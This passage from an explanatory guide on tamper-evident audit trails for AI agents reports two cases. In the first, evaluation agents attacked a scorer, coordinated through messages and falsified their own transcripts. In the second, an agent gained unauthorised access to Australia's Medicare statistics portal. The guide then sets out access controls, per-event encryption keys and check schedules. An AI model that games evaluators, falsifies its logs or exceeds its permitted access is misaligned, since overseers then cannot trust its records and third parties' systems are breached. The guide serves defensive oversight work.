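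The agents' reasoning was most useful for establishing motive. Hugging Face had inferred from the actions that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They also found agents that recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. A record of actions alone isn't enough to distinguish those agents from ones that misunderstood their instructions.

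The evidence about motive isn't conclusive. OpenAI's report, based on much the same material, still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, and a chain of thought may not reflect what caused an action. The messages are firmer evidence of coordination, because sending another agent an assignment is itself an action, whatever the sender's private reasoning.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had made at least part of the transcript show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they saw were small. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed them, because the entries were already false when the recorder first stored them. OpenAI found that its models were very explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the evaluator, so the reasoning text was a useful check on the record of actions.

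Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. They couldn't read everything themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. They also took "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

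OpenAI also set the dates in scope, supplied the transcripts and could redact non-public information. The researchers state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Unlike a reviewer who receives one fixed export, they could go back for more data. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts because they had complained about gaps.

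### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, but Australia's government learned of an earlier intrusion only when OpenAI emailed it, almost three months late. The agent had been researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents a minister tabled in parliament.

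| Date in Canberra | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gains access to the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | At least 29 days |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency notices the email | About 35 hours |
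| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 4 days |

The access happened on 18 June UTC, which was 19 June in Canberra. An investigator who searched the portal's logs for 18 June local time would have missed it.

OpenAI found the access during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had evidence of what the agent did, but that evidence was no help for weeks because no one had read the relevant part. The email then went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked daily. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

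OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records. That is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from the company whose agent was responsible. The government would need the portal's own logs to check this finding, and those logs cover only what the portal was set up to record.

### Who may read the trail

Services Australia couldn't have searched OpenAI's records in June, and OpenAI's staff evidently hadn't searched them. The accountant is the shop's independent checker and needs to be able to read its trail. The manager needs to read refunds and approvals, and the developer needs technical details to fix faults, but neither usually needs the text of customers' messages. A customer can ask for a copy of her own personal data, but not anyone else's.

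The agent shouldn't be able to read the trail or the reviewers' checks. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case extensively researched how to falsify their transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them. An agent that can see which entries trigger alerts can learn to avoid triggering them.

The shop can show an outsider a few events without opening the rest. The Flight Recorder encrypts each event's content under its own key, which it derives in two steps:

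```
batch key = HKDF( master secret, batch number )
event key = HKDF( batch key, event identifier )
```

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and nobody can feasibly recover its input from its output. If the accountant is investigating three events out of a thousand, the shop gives her three event keys. She decrypts those events and checks the contents against the hashes in the trail. She can't derive the keys to the other events or read their contents, but she can verify that the records are authentic and see details such as the time and the tool's name. That lets her notice if the shop has withheld a refund she ought to see.

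The arrangement depends on the shop's cooperation, and the shop could refuse to provide a key or lose the encrypted content. If a court makes the shop hand over a batch key, whoever receives it can read the whole batch.

Operators should also log reads of the trail. An employee can look up a neighbour's complaint without changing a row, so hashes can't reveal it. After an incident, a log of reads also shows who had seen the evidence and when. Each reviewer needs a separate login, since a shared `audit_reader` role would record the same name for every search.

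PostgreSQL's table triggers don't fire on reads, so the shop should record reviewers' searches by turning on statement logging for their roles and sending the server log to a machine that the database administrator doesn't control. A function that writes a row to an access table before it returns results isn't enough on its own, because a reviewer could call it inside a transaction, look at the results and roll the transaction back. The rollback would remove the row but not the entry in the server log. Searches may contain customers' names, so this log needs an expiry date too.

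### Scheduled checks and checks after a dispute

If the shop had verified its trail every Sunday, the accountant could have narrowed down when somebody changed the £40, which she couldn't do from the digests alone. Suppose the check passed on the first Sunday after the refunds and failed on the second. She would know that the change happened between those two Sundays, and could check it against the administrators' logins for that week.

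An administrator who knows the schedule could put the £40 back every Saturday night and change it again on Monday. Unannounced checks at irregular times make that harder. Each check should leave a record of who ran it, which digests they used and whether it passed, and a copy should go to the accountant. An alert about any failure should go to a named person who has to acknowledge it, because people who share an inbox can easily assume that someone else has dealt with it.

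A scheduled check can be almost entirely automatic. A program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the digests held outside, counts the rows and matches the refunds with the payment company's log. It checks everything briefly, without explaining what it finds. After a dispute, a person has to examine a few records closely, follow their links and ask other companies for evidence. Both sides also need to accept the result, so the reviewer should use digests that neither side could have changed, work on a preserved copy and write down each step for the other side's expert to repeat.

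The scheduled checks have to be frequent enough that evidence still exists for that later review. If the shop checked only once a quarter, it could discover an altered refund after the customer's messages and the model provider's copy of the answer had both been deleted. A weekly check would usually leave time to suspend the deletions and ask the provider to preserve what it has.
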